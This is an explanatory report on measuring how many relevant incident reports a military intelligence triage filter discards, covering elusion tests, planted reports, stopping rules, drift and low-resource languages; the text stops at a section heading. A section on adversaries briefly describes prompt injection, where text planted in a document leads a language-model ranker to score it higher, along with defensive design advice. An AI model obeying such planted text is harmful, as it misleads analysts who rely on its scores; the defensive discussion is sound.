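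Weighting can't correct for reports that had no chance of being shown, because that would mean dividing by zero. In a lending simulation by Valdrighi and colleagues, a more elaborate correction of this type failed badly when the lender used a strict cut-off, and reusing data from earlier rounds made almost no difference. Their own method, which assumes something close to the worst about rejected applicants within limits set by similar accepted applicants, came closest to a model that had everyone's results. But the lender has to know how much the chance of repayment can differ between similar people, and it can't learn that from accepted applicants alone. In one experiment, the researchers estimated it from a small group of applicants accepted at random. So even this method needs some exploration, and it would probably work less well on incident reports, where one word can be the only difference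 between a food delivery and a delivery of explosives.

### A test set that feedback never touches

A unit can easily miss all of these faults if it tests the filter on reports that analysts marked in their normal work. Those reports all scored high enough to be shown, so the test contains none of the filter's worst mistakes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a medical study of patients whose doctors cannot observe their recovery once treatment ends, warns that testing only on cases with known outcomes can give biased results. Stoecker and colleagues note that adding users' feedback to a recommender system's test data distorts the evaluation in the same way.

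The unit should therefore draw its test reports at random from everything it received, including reports the filter would discard. Analysts should label them without seeing the filter's scores, and engineers should never train the filter on them. Labeling a test set of 3,000 reports, as in the earlier example, would take one analyst 100 hours. The set also goes out of date. A test set drawn before the first drone delivery contains no drone reports, so the filter could score well on it while hiding every drone report that arrives later. The unit therefore has to keep adding recent reports.

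## Measuring how many relevant reports were dropped

People who use a search system every day can be badly wrong about how much it misses. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested an IBM keyword search system on just under 40,000 documents that lawyers needed for the defense of a large corporate lawsuit. The two lead lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew the case ran the searches, and the lawyers judged the results and could request as many further searches as they liked. A search ended only when the lawyer confirmed in writing that the results were satisfactory, meaning that the lawyer believed they included more than 75% of the relevant documents.

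On average, the searches had found 20% of the relevant documents, with recall ranging from 2.8% to 78.7% across the 40 requests that the researchers measured. They used the other 11 requests to check their methods. Precision averaged 79%, so about four in five of the documents that the lawyers saw were relevant, and nothing in those documents suggested that most of the relevant ones were missing.

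Blair and Maron looked for what the searches had missed by drawing random samples from parts of the database that seemed likely to hold relevant documents. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing that they were not search results. Relevant documents elsewhere in the database were not counted, so true recall was probably below 20%. The test took six months and cost almost half a million dollars.

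Most of the misses occurred because the searches and the documents used different words. The lawyers searched for "accident," but people involved in it called it an "event," a "situation" or a "difficulty." The researchers found four other names for one device and stopped looking after 40 hours only because they had run out of time. Salton (1986) considered the IBM system typical of the text search then in use, so an unusually bad product can't explain the result.

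Later systems have done much better. Cormack and Grossman cite results from a 2009 exercise on 569,034 emails, of which 0.3% to 1.5% were relevant, depending on the topic. The results ranged from 86.5% recall with 67.3% precision to 69.2% recall with 88.4% precision. But an intelligence unit can't assume its own filter does as well, and it has the same difficulty checking as the lawyers did.

Precision is easy to measure because analysts read the reports that the filter shows. Recall is harder because it also depends on how many relevant reports the filter discarded, and nobody has read those. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that analysts' relevance marks on the reports shown cannot supply that number. Two units could have identical filters and identical marks, even if every discarded report were irrelevant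 in one unit and relevant in the other. A method that uses only the marks must give both units the same answer, so it can't rule out that every discarded report was relevant.

### A random control set

The most direct method uses a random test set like the one described in the last section, which lawyers call a control set. Engineers run the filter on it and count:

recall ≈ relevant control reports shown / all relevant control reports

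The estimate is more reliable when the set contains more relevant reports. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, calculated how many of these a system must find before its users can be 95% confident that recall is at least 80%. The last two columns below add the reading workload for a unit where 2% of reports are relevant and every report takes two minutes to read.

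| Relevant reports in the control set | Number the filter must show | Reports to label | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 700 | 23 hours |
| 50 | 45 | 2,500 | 83 hours |
| 158 | 135 | 7,900 | 263 hours |
| 457 | 380 | 22,850 | 762 hours |

A small control set takes little effort, but many good filters will fail the test. A filter with a true recall of 90% would keep all 14 relevant reports only 23% of the time, and a single labeling mistake could also make it fail. The same filter would pass the test with 158 relevant reports about 97% of the time.

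The rarer relevant reports are, the more reports analysts must label to find them. In one news category that Lewis and colleagues used, about 0.24% of the stories were relevant, so a random sample contained about 410 irrelevant stories for each relevant one. Reveal's *Continuous Multimodal Learning*, which names national intelligence as one use for document-review software, adds that labeling a control set can be too slow for a fast-moving investigation, and that the set stays the same while the definition of relevance changes. Reveal sells an alternative, but both problems apply to a unit whose requirements change every few weeks.

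### Reading a sample of the discarded reports

The filter shows most of the relevant reports in a control set anyway. If a unit's analysts have already read and marked everything shown, they can check the discarded reports instead. Lawyers call this check an elusion test, and elusion is the share of discarded reports that are relevant.

The unit fixes the filter and its cut-off, draws an audit sample of n discarded reports at random, and has someone label them. If k of them are relevant, the estimated elusion is k/n. With F relevant reports found and D reports discarded,

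recall ≈ F / (F + D × k/n)

Suppose a filter has found 200 relevant reports and discarded 10,000. An analyst reads 300 of the discarded reports, which takes ten hours, and none is relevant. The formula gives a recall of 100%, but the sample could have been lucky. If 1% of the discarded reports were relevant, a sample of 300 would contain none of them about 5% of the time. The 95% upper bound on elusion after a clean sample is

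1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which for n = 300 is 0.99%, and 3/n is a good shortcut. The filter may therefore have missed up to about 100 relevant reports, and its recall may be as low as 200/300, or 67%.

If the analyst had found one relevant report in the 300, the upper bound on elusion would have been about 1.6%. At that bound, 157 relevant reports would have been missed and recall would have been 56%.

A tighter bound needs a larger sample. The table assumes that the analyst finds nothing relevant.

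| Missed reports the test cannot rule out | Lowest possible recall | Upper bound on elusion | Sample needed | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67% | 1% | 299 | 10 hours |
| 50 | 80% | 0.5% | 598 | 20 hours |
| 22 | 90% | 0.22% | 1,361 | 45 hours |
| 10 | 95% | 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 hours |

The larger samples are slightly bigger than necessary because the formula doesn't account for each report read leaving fewer unread. About 2,400 reports would be enough for the last row.

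A larger sample is also less likely to contain no relevant reports. A filter needs a true recall of about 95% to have an even chance of passing the 598-report test, which establishes a recall of 80%. A unit should therefore expect to find a few relevant reports in its sample and plan for a larger one.

When relevant reports are rare, the analyst has to read many more of the discarded ones to check recall. If the filter had found 20 relevant reports instead of 200, a recall of 80% would allow only five misses among the 10,000 discarded reports. The analyst would have to read about 3,900 of them and find no relevant ones. Choosing the reports more cleverly can't reduce this number without assumptions about where the misses are. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that the minimum number of reports to read grows in proportion to the number discarded divided by the number of misses to be ruled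 out. They also warn against quoting misses as a share of all reports, because if 1% of all reports are relevant, misses equal to 0.5% of all reports are half of the relevant ones.

If analysts left many of the shown reports unread, the number of relevant reports among them is also unknown, and the unit can sample both the shown and the discarded reports. In an example by Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, a filter shows 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. An auditor finds 100 relevant sentences in a sample of 500 shown sentences and none in a sample of 300 discarded ones. With 95% confidence, at least 4,983 of the shown sentences and at most 853 of the discarded ones are relevant, so recall is at least 85%. A single relevant sentence in the discarded sample would have lowered that minimum to 79%.

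### How an elusion test can mislead

The person reading the audit sample may judge it more strictly than analysts judge the queue. Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, in *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, describe a lawsuit over a collapsed Irish insurance company, with more than 300 million documents and a testing budget of about €3 million. The reviewers were experienced barristers. They had a reason to mark as few documents in the sample relevant as possible, because each one they marked made the project's recall look worse. For this reason, the paper calls recall estimates from elusion tests "highly unreliable."

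Individual reviewers' standards also changed during the work. In one four-person review, a barrister was still marking at least 86% of the documents in most batches as relevant after the other three had almost run out of relevant documents. If a reviewer that lenient marks the queue and a stricter colleague marks the audit sample, the two numbers in the recall formula are based on different standards of relevance.

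Mixing the audit reports into the ordinary queue helps, as it does with the random reports used for exploration, because analysts then judge them without knowing which ones they are. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues built this kind of blind judgment into the Irish review reported in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (2024), and Blair and Maron did something similar in 1985.

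Auditors also overlook relevant reports. If the unit knows that its auditor recognizes at least a share s of them, it can correct for this by dividing the upper bound on elusion by s. The junior lawyers in Redgrave's test accepted only 66% of the documents that the expert thought relevant. With an auditor like that, the upper bound from the 300-report sample would rise from 100 missed reports to about 150, and recall could be as low as 57%.

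Repeating the test until the filter passes makes the result unreliable. Lewis and colleagues describe a common practice in which reviewers draw a sample, add it to the training data if it contains anything relevant, and later draw another. A filter with an elusion of 1% has only a 5% chance of passing a single 300-report test, but about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten such tests, even if it never improves. The sampled reports make good training examples, but the retrained filter then needs a fresh sample, and the unit should report every test, including the failures.

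Lawyers also developed what *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) calls "an odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, because that many are enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. In the worked example, an elusion of 2% would mean 200 missed reports and a recall of 50%. A sample of 2,399 gives a much narrower range when relevant reports are rare, but a unit should choose its sample size based on how many misses it can tolerate.

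### Planting reports

Instead of searching for relevant reports, a unit can put some in. Staff write or select reports that they know are relevant, feed them to the filter with the day's traffic, and count how many it would show:

recall on planted reports = planted reports shown / planted reports

Testing the filter with planted reports avoids the large samples that low prevalence would require, because every planted report is relevant. If the filter passes all 14 planted reports, the unit can be 95% confident that the filter's recall on reports of that kind is at least 80%. Software should remove the planted reports before they reach analysts, since a false warning of an attack could end up in a real assessment.

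The main weakness is that planted reports may not resemble the ones the filter misses. If someone writes 14 reports about buried bombs using the vocabulary of the written criteria, the result will be excellent, but it won't show whether the filter misses reports about drone deliveries. Copies of reports that the filter found last month have the same problem. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari similarly point out that relevant items taken only from the selected pile don't represent relevant items in general.

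Planting works better as a test for particular weaknesses. The same paper describes altering known relevant items by a fixed rule, such as paraphrasing them or adding misspellings or scanning errors, and counting how many variants the filter drops. Misspellings such as "guage" hid relevant documents in Blair and Maron's test. A unit could respell militia names, replace "roadside bomb" with soldiers' slang, or cut a report to one sentence. The results apply only to the changes tried, but if the filter drops a report because of one misspelling, engineers can fix that fault the same day.

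### Comparing two filters

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. The method, capture-recapture, also works with two filters. If filter A finds a relevant reports, filter B finds b, and both find the same m, the estimated total is

N ≈ a × b / m

Suppose filter A finds 200 relevant reports, filter B finds 150, and 120 are on both lists. B found 120 of A's 200, which suggests that it finds 60% of relevant reports in general. If so, its 150 reports would imply a total of 250, and A's recall would be 200/250, or 80%. Analysts only have to read the reports that at least one filter selected.

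In the screening study by Figalová and colleagues, the leader found 262 eligible papers and the assistants found 260, with 212 in common. The formula therefore gives an estimate of 262 × 260 / 212, or about 321 eligible papers. That is close to the 316 that people and software found together, although nobody knows the true total.

The estimate depends on the two filters making unrelated mistakes. Suppose 50 more relevant reports describe drone deliveries, and both filters miss them all. The true total is then 300 and A's recall is 67%, but a, b and m haven't changed, so the formula still gives 80%. Reports that are hard for one filter to classify are usually hard for the other, so this method tends to overstate recall.

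It helps to compare filters that work in different ways, such as a keyword list and a classifier, or to use an analyst's own searches as the second filter. Two language models are a poor pair. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) cites research by Fröbe and colleagues showing that language models agree with one another about relevance more than they agree with people. Even with a good pair, a low estimate is only weak evidence that few reports were missed, though a high one means that many probably were.

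### Deciding when to stop reading

An analyst who works down a ranked list, or searches old reports for everything about one militia, has to decide when to stop. Lawyers and medical reviewers have the same problem, particularly when they use continuous active learning, and researchers have proposed many stopping rules for them.

Lewis and colleagues show that a review stops too early if it ends as soon as it has found the desired share of the relevant documents in a random sample labeled in advance. In their simplest example, every document is relevant and the goal is a recall of 50%. With a sample of ten, the review stops at the fifth sample document, which on average comes after only about 45% of the collection. Because the rule checks repeatedly and stops at the first success, it tends to stop when the sample happens to overstate recall. Repeated elusion tests have the same problem.

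The proposed solution is to set a higher number in advance, using the figures in the control-set table. With 50 relevant sample documents and a goal of 80%, reviewers continue until they have found 45 of them, rather than 40. The rule works whatever order people read in, so it suits analysts who mix ranked lists with their own searches. A larger sample often reduces the total work, because a small one can keep reviewers reading long after they have met the goal. For one subject in a test on Reuters news stories, the most laborious of 100 trials took 14 times as much work with 14 relevant sample documents as with 30.

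Newer rules base the decision to stop on whether the reader has an answer yet. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) tested such rules on 135 sets of studies on the accuracy of medical tests. The better rule stops when the estimated accuracy is clearly above or below a chosen threshold. When the question was whether a test gives false alarms more than 10% of the time, this rule reached the same answer as the full evidence in 97% of cases, while skipping 85% of the documents and finding only 31% of the relevant ones.

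The new rule skipped 74% of the documents and led to the same answer as the full evidence 93% of the time on whether a test detects at least 75% of patients with the disease. An older rule, which stops when relevant documents become scarce, skipped slightly more and led to the same answer 98% of the time. So the new rule's advantage is less clear than the first result suggests.

It also suits medicine better than intelligence. Each medical study adjusts an average, so after 20 consistent studies the next rarely changes the answer. But 20 reports that a road is quiet don't make the next report, about a bomb under a bridge, any less important. The criticism of recall behind these rules is still fair. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) notes that current rules count relevant documents without considering what each one contains.

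### Using a language model to label the audit sample

If a language model labeled the audit sample, a unit could check all 10,000 discarded reports instead of 300. Research on search engines gives some support for using a model this way. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) describes studies in which language models' labels produced nearly the same ranking of search systems as people's labels, although the labels often differed on individual documents. Labels like these are good enough for choosing the better of two filters, but an elusion test needs more accurate ones because one or two labels can change its result.

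Language models also tend to label documents relevant more readily than people do. In *NormasTCU* (2026), a test on Portuguese-language documents, every model labeled fewer documents irrelevant than any of the human judges did. When nearly all the documents are irrelevant, even a low rate of such errors can make a filter's recall look much worse than it is. Suppose a filter keeps 200 relevant reports and discards 10,000 reports, 50 of them relevant. A model recognizes 40 of those 50 but also wrongly accepts 2% of the other 9,950, which is 199 reports. It therefore labels 239 discarded reports relevant, and a unit relying on those labels would estimate the filter's recall at 46% instead of the true 80%.

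The unit can correct for this if it knows the model's error rates. With s the share of relevant reports that the model accepts and f the share of irrelevant ones,

true elusion = (share labeled relevant − f) / (s − f)

Here that is (0.0239 − 0.02) / (0.8 − 0.02), or 0.5%, which is right. But the unit would estimate 75 missed reports if it believed f was 1.8%, and 24 if it believed f was 2.2%. Measuring f that precisely would take thousands of human labels, which is the work the model was supposed to save.

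Overestimating recall is more dangerous. If the filter and the judge are similar models, both may reject the drone reports, and the audit will show high recall despite the missed reports. *Judging the Judges* (2025) raises this risk of circular evaluation, and *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026) cites evidence that language models favor search systems built on language models. A correction formula can help only if people have labeled some of the reports that both models reject.

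A language model is more useful for deciding which discarded reports people should read first. In the example, an analyst could read all 239 flagged reports in about eight hours and recover 40 relevant ones. Those 40 show that the filter's recall is at most 200/240, or 83%. Ten relevant reports are still among the 9,761 that the model rejected, so the analyst should also read a random sample of those. Even if all the reports in a sample of 300 are irrelevant, up to about 97 relevant ones could still be missing. The model therefore hardly reduces the random reading needed to bound the number that remain.

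### Recall for the reports that matter most

A filter can have high average recall and still drop many relevant reports of one kind. The figures below are invented, but a filter trained mostly on English patrol reports could easily produce similar ones.

| Source | Relevant reports | Shown | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol reports in English | 170 | 165 | 97% |
| Allied force's reports in French | 35 | 29 | 83% |
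| Machine-translated local radio | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| All | 220 | 200 | 91% |

If the radio stations are the first to hear about roadblocks, the unit is losing most of its earliest warnings while the overall figure stays above 90%.

A simple random audit would probably not reveal this. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 discarded reports come from local radio. A random sample of 300 would include about 15 of them. If none of those 15 were relevant, the upper bound on elusion among the radio reports would still be 18%, or 90 missed reports. Reading 150 radio reports instead would take five hours, and if none were relevant, the bound would fall to about ten missed reports.

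Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show how to combine such samples. The unit divides the discarded reports into groups, bounds the elusion in each, multiplies each bound by the group's share of the discarded reports, and adds up the results. It also has to divide the allowed chance of error among the groups. If five groups share it equally, each bound needs 99% confidence for the total to have 95%.

The unit should choose its groups before it looks at the results. It can't test every combination of five event types, three languages and four sources, because there are 60. Finding 14 relevant reports for each would mean labeling at least 42,000 reports at 2% prevalence, or 1,400 hours of reading. Testing event type, language and source separately leaves 12 groups, and planted reports can cover those with too few real examples. Some groups will look bad by chance, so a poor result is a reason to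 read more reports from that group before changing the filter.

An intelligence unit should also measure recall separately for the most serious reports. A filter that shows 199 of 200 relevant reports has a recall of 99.5%, whether the missing one repeats old news or identifies the bridge where a bomb will go off tomorrow. The lawyers in Blair and Maron's study sorted relevant documents into vital, satisfactory and marginal, and an intelligence unit could do the same.

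Sampling can't reliably catch a single discarded warning. If one warning is among 10,000 discarded reports, an audit of 300 has a 3% chance of including it, and an analyst would have to read 9,500 to have a 95% chance. To catch such a warning, the unit has to rely on rules that override the score and on planted warnings that test those rules. After an attack, analysts should also search all the stored reports for anything that pointed to it and check how the filter scored each one. This search comes too late to prevent that attack, but it may reveal a fault that is still causing the filter to discard other warnings.

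## When events, reporting habits or an adversary change

An audit measures what a filter missed among the reports that arrived while the audit ran. Later reports may be different, and recall can then fall even though the software is the same. Engineers call this drift, and the remedy depends on what has changed.

Events can change after a filter is trained. If the armed group near the port road stops running checkpoints and starts kidnapping truck drivers, a filter trained on checkpoint reports gives a low score to a report of a missing driver and has to be trained on new examples.

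Wording can also change while events stay the same. For example, a new brigade may take over the patrols and write "VCP," for vehicle checkpoint, where the last brigade wrote "checkpoint." Without the 1.8 points that "checkpoint" contributed, the earlier report of armed men near a market drops from a 23% probability of being relevant to about 5%. Once someone notices the change, an engineer can fix this in minutes by setting the software to treat the two terms as the same.

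A new intelligence requirement does more damage, because it makes old labels wrong. For example, a commander who had asked which groups could close the port road might now ask which roads food convoys can use. Analysts have spent months marking reports of normal traffic "not useful," but the commander now needs those reports. Retraining on the old labels would reinforce the mistake, so the unit has to rewrite the criteria and label reports again. A statistical check on incoming text won't detect the problem, since the reports look the same as before.

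Holzinger and Colletti (2026) give the technical names for these changes in *Drift Happens*. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right label for any given input stays the same, as with the new abbreviation. In label shift, the frequency of each label changes. In concept drift, the right label for the same input changes, as with the new requirement. A new kind of event usually changes both the text of relevant reports and how common they are.

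### Measured losses on later periods and new crises

How much a text classifier's performance declines over time depends heavily on the task. Holzinger and Colletti trained models to sort scientific abstracts into seven subjects, using papers up to a given year, and tested them on later papers. On a scale where 50% is random ranking and 100% is perfect, most models scored 97–98% on papers from the training period and about three points lower on later ones. Two models lost around seven points. They also cite an earlier benchmark that found a loss of roughly 20% on a related task. A ranking measure can miss some of the harm to a filter, because reports may keep their order while their scores fall below a fixed cut-off.

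The same researchers trained models to predict star ratings from the text of Amazon reviews. The models that fitted the training reviews most closely deteriorated fastest. Their error rose by up to 18% on later reviews, compared with 10–12% for a simpler model that ignored word order. So the filter that scores best on a unit's test today may not be the best one in six months.

Tests on old reports also become less useful as the reports age. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports that language models' losses grew steadily as the years of their training and test text grew further apart, and grew more when the test text was newer.

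Retraining helps but may not restore the original performance. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) followed fraud detectors over four successive periods. The F1 score of a detector that nobody updated fell from 0.27 to 0.20, while the best retrained version fell from 0.30 to 0.22. These detectors did not classify text, and fraud became slightly rarer, which lowers F1 by itself.

A new crisis is a harder test for a classifier than a new month of data. Seeberger, Freisinger and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing to Unseen Disaster Events*, trained classifiers on tweets about earlier disasters and tested them on later ones. A standard model's recall, averaged over categories such as damage and missing people, was 69% on one collection and about 50% on the other two. The study gives no scores for disasters seen in training, so it doesn't show how much of the shortfall came from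 the change of event.

It does identify one cause, the models' reliance on place names, hashtags and numbers from past disasters. Randomly hiding these during training raised recall by four to five points on the two harder collections and by less than one on the other. An intelligence unit could hide village and militia names in some of its training reports, so that the filter learns to recognize reports of roadblocks in general. But a name can be what makes a report relevant, so the unit should keep a separate rule that always shows reports naming certain groups.

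### Copying a filter to another command

A filter built for one command and copied to another would face every kind of drift from its first day, because the armed groups, the report writers and the commander's questions would all be different. *Towards reliable multimodal disaster severity assessment through preference optimization* (2026) makes a similar point about disasters, which people describe differently depending on local geography and reporting culture. The Army's "hub and spoke" plan to link intelligence across regions would make it tempting to copy filters this way.

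In the closest public test, *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (Muki and Owolabi, 2026), models sorted short descriptions of real conflict events into six types, such as battles, riots and protests. The test used 1,000 events each from Nigeria and neighboring Cameroon, drawn from ACLED, a public database of political violence. Four small general-purpose language models classified 65–79% of events correctly in Nigeria and 62–70% in Cameroon. Two models trained on 81,104 African events from the same database reached 97% in Nigeria and 94% and 96% in Cameroon.

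Although the study didn't test copying a model trained on one country alone, and its models predicted event type rather than relevance, it is good evidence that a model's score in one country doesn't hold in a neighboring one, and that training on similar reports narrows the gap. The second command should therefore copy the software, the labeling form and the audit procedure, but set its own criteria and cut-off, and test the filter on a few hundred local reports before using it to hide any.

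Old marks from the first command may help for a while. Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Labels Does a Language Need?*, tested a similar kind of borrowing with news stories in 16 languages spoken in Africa, using a simple classifier that counts short strings of letters. With only 25 labeled stories in the target language, adding all the labeled stories from the other languages raised F1 by 0.20 on average. The gain shrank to 0.03 at 400 labels and was gone by 800. With all the available target-language labels, the borrowed stories made the results worse in nine of the 16 languages. If marks from another region behave the same way, a command should drop them once it has several hundred of its own.

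### Languages with little training text

U.S. Africa Command has an unusually severe language problem, because its area covers more than 50 countries and Africans speak over 2,000 languages. Its chief science, technology and innovation officer, Lt. Col. Jared Bindl, told a conference that languages with few resources were one of its priorities, as Heckmann (2025) reported in *Africom Wants Multilingual AI*. In *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) found that African languages made up less than 0.5% of the documents in one large collection used to train language models. Of the three models from 2024 and 2025 whose results they compiled, the best identified the right topic for 75% of texts in African languages, compared with 88% of texts in the languages of western, northern and southern Europe.

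A filter trained in one language and used unchanged in another can be close to useless. Vangala and colleagues tested this for every pair of languages, comparing the borrowed classifier with always guessing the most common category and with a classifier trained in the target language. The median borrowed classifier closed 13% of the gap between those two scores for news topics and 4% for the sentiment of tweets. If guessing scored 0.10 and training in the target language scored 0.80, a typical borrowed news classifier would score 0.19. Classifiers trained in English worked well on Nigerian Pidgin, which shares much of English's vocabulary, and those trained in Tigrinya worked fairly well on Amharic, which uses the same script. Belonging to the same language family did not help by itself.

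Larger multilingual models transfer better, but they still perform much worse in a language they weren't trained on for the task. In *Cross-Lingual Transfer for Low-Resource Natural Language Processing* (2025), the best model scored an F1 of 79% at finding the words that signal an event in English text. After training only in English, it scored about 50% in Chinese, and another model scored zero.

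Newer models have narrowed the gap. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested this year's models on separating harmful from harmless requests in ten African languages. The commercial models generally did well, although one scored about 15% lower than in English. A fairly small open model with extra African-language training reached an F1 of 91%. That is encouraging for remote posts, because an officer from U.S. European Command warned at the same conference that large models need too much computing power to run there. But half of the test requests were harmful, whereas perhaps 2% of incident reports are relevant. With so few relevant reports, even a low false-alarm rate would fill the queue with irrelevant ones.

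The errors also differed by model. Some specialized safety filters mostly missed harmful text in African languages, while others mostly flagged harmless text. A triage filter that missed relevant reports in the same way would leave few Hausa reports in the queue, and analysts might not notice that any were missing. For a new language, a unit needs a native speaker to label local reports. Vangala and colleagues found that classifying news topics took about 400 labels to reach 90% of the full-data score in the median language, while classifying sentiment in short, informal tweets took thousands. Incident reports probably fall between the two.

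### What an adversary could do

An adversary could also try to mislead the filter by avoiding the words it relies on, flooding the channel with reports that look relevant, submitting false reports, or placing instructions in text that a language model will process. The last method has the strongest experimental support, but there is no public evidence that anyone has used any of these methods against a military triage system.

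Changing the wording of a report can change a classifier's output. Muki and Owolabi added phrases to event descriptions without changing the events described. In the Nigerian reports, "unprovoked" and "using excessive force" changed the label in about 20% of cases, compared with 4% for neutral edits. The same phrases had no clear effect in Cameroon, and the study's most dramatic figure, a 67% rate for "violating human rights," is based on six cases. The models trained on conflict reports were much less affected. Whether an armed group could learn which words a secret filter favors is conjecture, but a group that changes its code words for other reasons may change the filter's output unintentionally.

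Flooding the system with decoy reports is also conjecture. If analysts can read 600 reports a day and 150 of the top-scoring ones are decoys, they lose a quarter of their reading time. The harm could outlast the flood, because analysts would mark the decoys "not useful" and retraining would lower the scores of real reports that use the same words. Grouping near-identical reports and keeping marks on suspected decoys out of the training data would limit both effects.

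A filter gives little protection against false reports, an old form of deception. *Machine Learning for Intelligence* (Voutaz, 2025), a paper from the Swiss defense procurement office, describes how fabricated images of troops or vehicles could draw an opponent into an ambush. A filter that screens only for relevance should show the analyst a false report that appears relevant and leave the analyst to decide whether to believe it.

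Planted instructions, known as prompt injection, work only on language models, because a classifier that adds up word weights can't follow an instruction. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) describes experiments in which text planted in a document led language models to rank that document higher than they should have. *PhantomLint* (2025) reports hidden instructions in real academic papers, theses and web pages, some apparently meant to win favorable reviews from AI tools. But *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) reports that such instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked the model for criticism.

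Software updates may never remove this weakness completely. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that a language model does not internally distinguish data from instructions. The Record quotes the agency as calling this a "residual risk" that organizations must manage through careful design and operation. For triage, that means letting the model return only a score, running a simple classifier alongside it, and having a person review any report that seems to address the software. Such a report is worth reading because somebody expected a machine to read it. Press stories and social media posts deserve the most suspicion, since an outsider can write them more easily than a patrol report.

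### Why steady precision can hide falling recall

Precision is the figure a unit sees every day, but it is a poor way to detect any of these changes. The table starts with the best filter from the first example.

| Situation | Relevant reports received | Relevant shown | Irrelevant shown | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal week | 60 | 50 | 110 | 31% | 83% |
| Group adds kidnappings, which the filter hides | 100 | 50 | 110 | 31% | 50% |
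| Fighting dies down | 30 | 25 | 110 | 19% | 83% |

When the kidnappings start, 40 more relevant reports arrive and the filter discards them all. The analysts' queue is the same as before, so precision doesn't change, but recall drops by 33 points. When the fighting dies down, precision falls sharply although the filter works as well as ever. A unit that retrained whenever precision fell would therefore retrain unnecessarily when the fighting died down and fail to retrain when the kidnappings started.

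### A weekly routine

Voutaz writes that intelligence services still need methods to detect drift automatically while a model is in use, so a unit shouldn't rely on software to warn it of drift. No tested thresholds for military triage appear to be public, so the ones below are starting points for a unit to adjust.

| Track each week | Warning sign | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received, by source and language | A source doubles or goes quiet | Check the data feed and ask the source |
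| Share of each source's reports shown | A rise or fall of a third | Read 50 of that source's discarded reports |
| Common words that are missing from the training reports | New names, weapons or abbreviations | Search the discarded reports for them |
| Relevant reports in a random 100 discarded ones | Two or more | Start a full audit |
| Planted reports shown | A miss on a type it used to show | Compare with the previous version |
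| Wording of the requirement | Any change of meaning | Rewrite the criteria and relabel before retraining |

Reading 100 discarded reports takes a little over three hours. In the normal week above, ten of about 2,840 discarded reports are relevant, and a sample of 100 has only about a 5% chance of containing two or more of them. After the kidnappings start, 50 of about 2,880 are relevant, and the chance rises to 52% each week, or 89% for at least one such sample in three weeks. Because this alarm is slow, the search for new words matters. An analyst who sees "ransom" appear for the first time can find the kidnapping reports the same day.

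If the audit finds a new kind of event or new wording, the unit should collect and label more examples, then retrain the model. Before switching to the new version, it should run both versions on the same week's reports. Suppose each version selects 600 reports, and 540 are on both lists. Analysts have already read the old version's 600, so they need to read only the 60 that the new version alone selected, which takes two hours. If nine of those are relevant, and three of the 60 that only the old version selected are, the new version's list has six more relevant reports. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 15% of the time, so it is worth comparing the versions for a second or third week.

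The new version must also still work on old cases. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) describes a test for language models that includes unchanged facts, because an update that corrects outdated facts can make the model less accurate on the others. Similarly, a filter retrained on reports of kidnappings could get worse at finding reports of roadside bombs. The unit should keep a fixed set of older reports that are still relevant under today's requirement, and record each version's recall separately on that set and on recent reports.

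### When to roll back, and when to read everything

A unit should return to the previous version if the new one hides a serious warning that the old one would have shown, if it fails a test with planted reports that the old one passed, or if engineers find that it was trained on false or mislabeled reports. To be able to do this, the unit must save each version with its cut-off, criteria and training marks. After the switch, the old version should rescore everything that arrived while the faulty one was running, and analysts should read whatever it would have shown.

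Rolling back to an earlier version of the model can undo a bad update, but it can't correct for drift. The previous version was trained on even fewer reports of kidnappings than the current one, and if the intelligence requirement has changed, every earlier version was trained for the old requirement.

In those cases, the unit should stop using the filter to hide reports. It should do the same when reports start arriving in an untested language, when it suspects manipulation, or when an audit puts recall below the commander's minimum and nobody knows why. Few units have enough analysts to read all 3,000 reports, so most will have to read only some of them. If 240 come from the port area, one analyst can read those in eight hours while the filter sorts the rest. If the whole filter is suspect, the analysts will have to choose reports by sender, place and subject line, and the commander should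 know how many reports nobody has read. The filter can start hiding reports again once it passes an audit on reports that arrived after the change.

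## How analysts work with a filtered queue

Analysts spend most of their time on the reports the filter selects. Israel Soong, deputy director of the CIA's Office of AI, looks forward to a day when software agents have "already triaged the overnight intelligence for you" before the morning coffee, according to the trade-press article *Spies Adopt AI But Doubts Arise About Its Reliability*. The usual reassurance is that a person still reviews the output and will catch the software's errors.

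Analysts can catch only some of the filter's mistakes. They can reject an irrelevant report within a couple of minutes of opening it, but they can't question a relevant report that never appeared. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, leads to two kinds of error. Psychologists call it an error of commission when people act on a machine's bad advice, and an error of omission when they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. A hidden report leads to an error of omission, but the experiments closest to military work have measured only errors of commission.

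### Following bad advice

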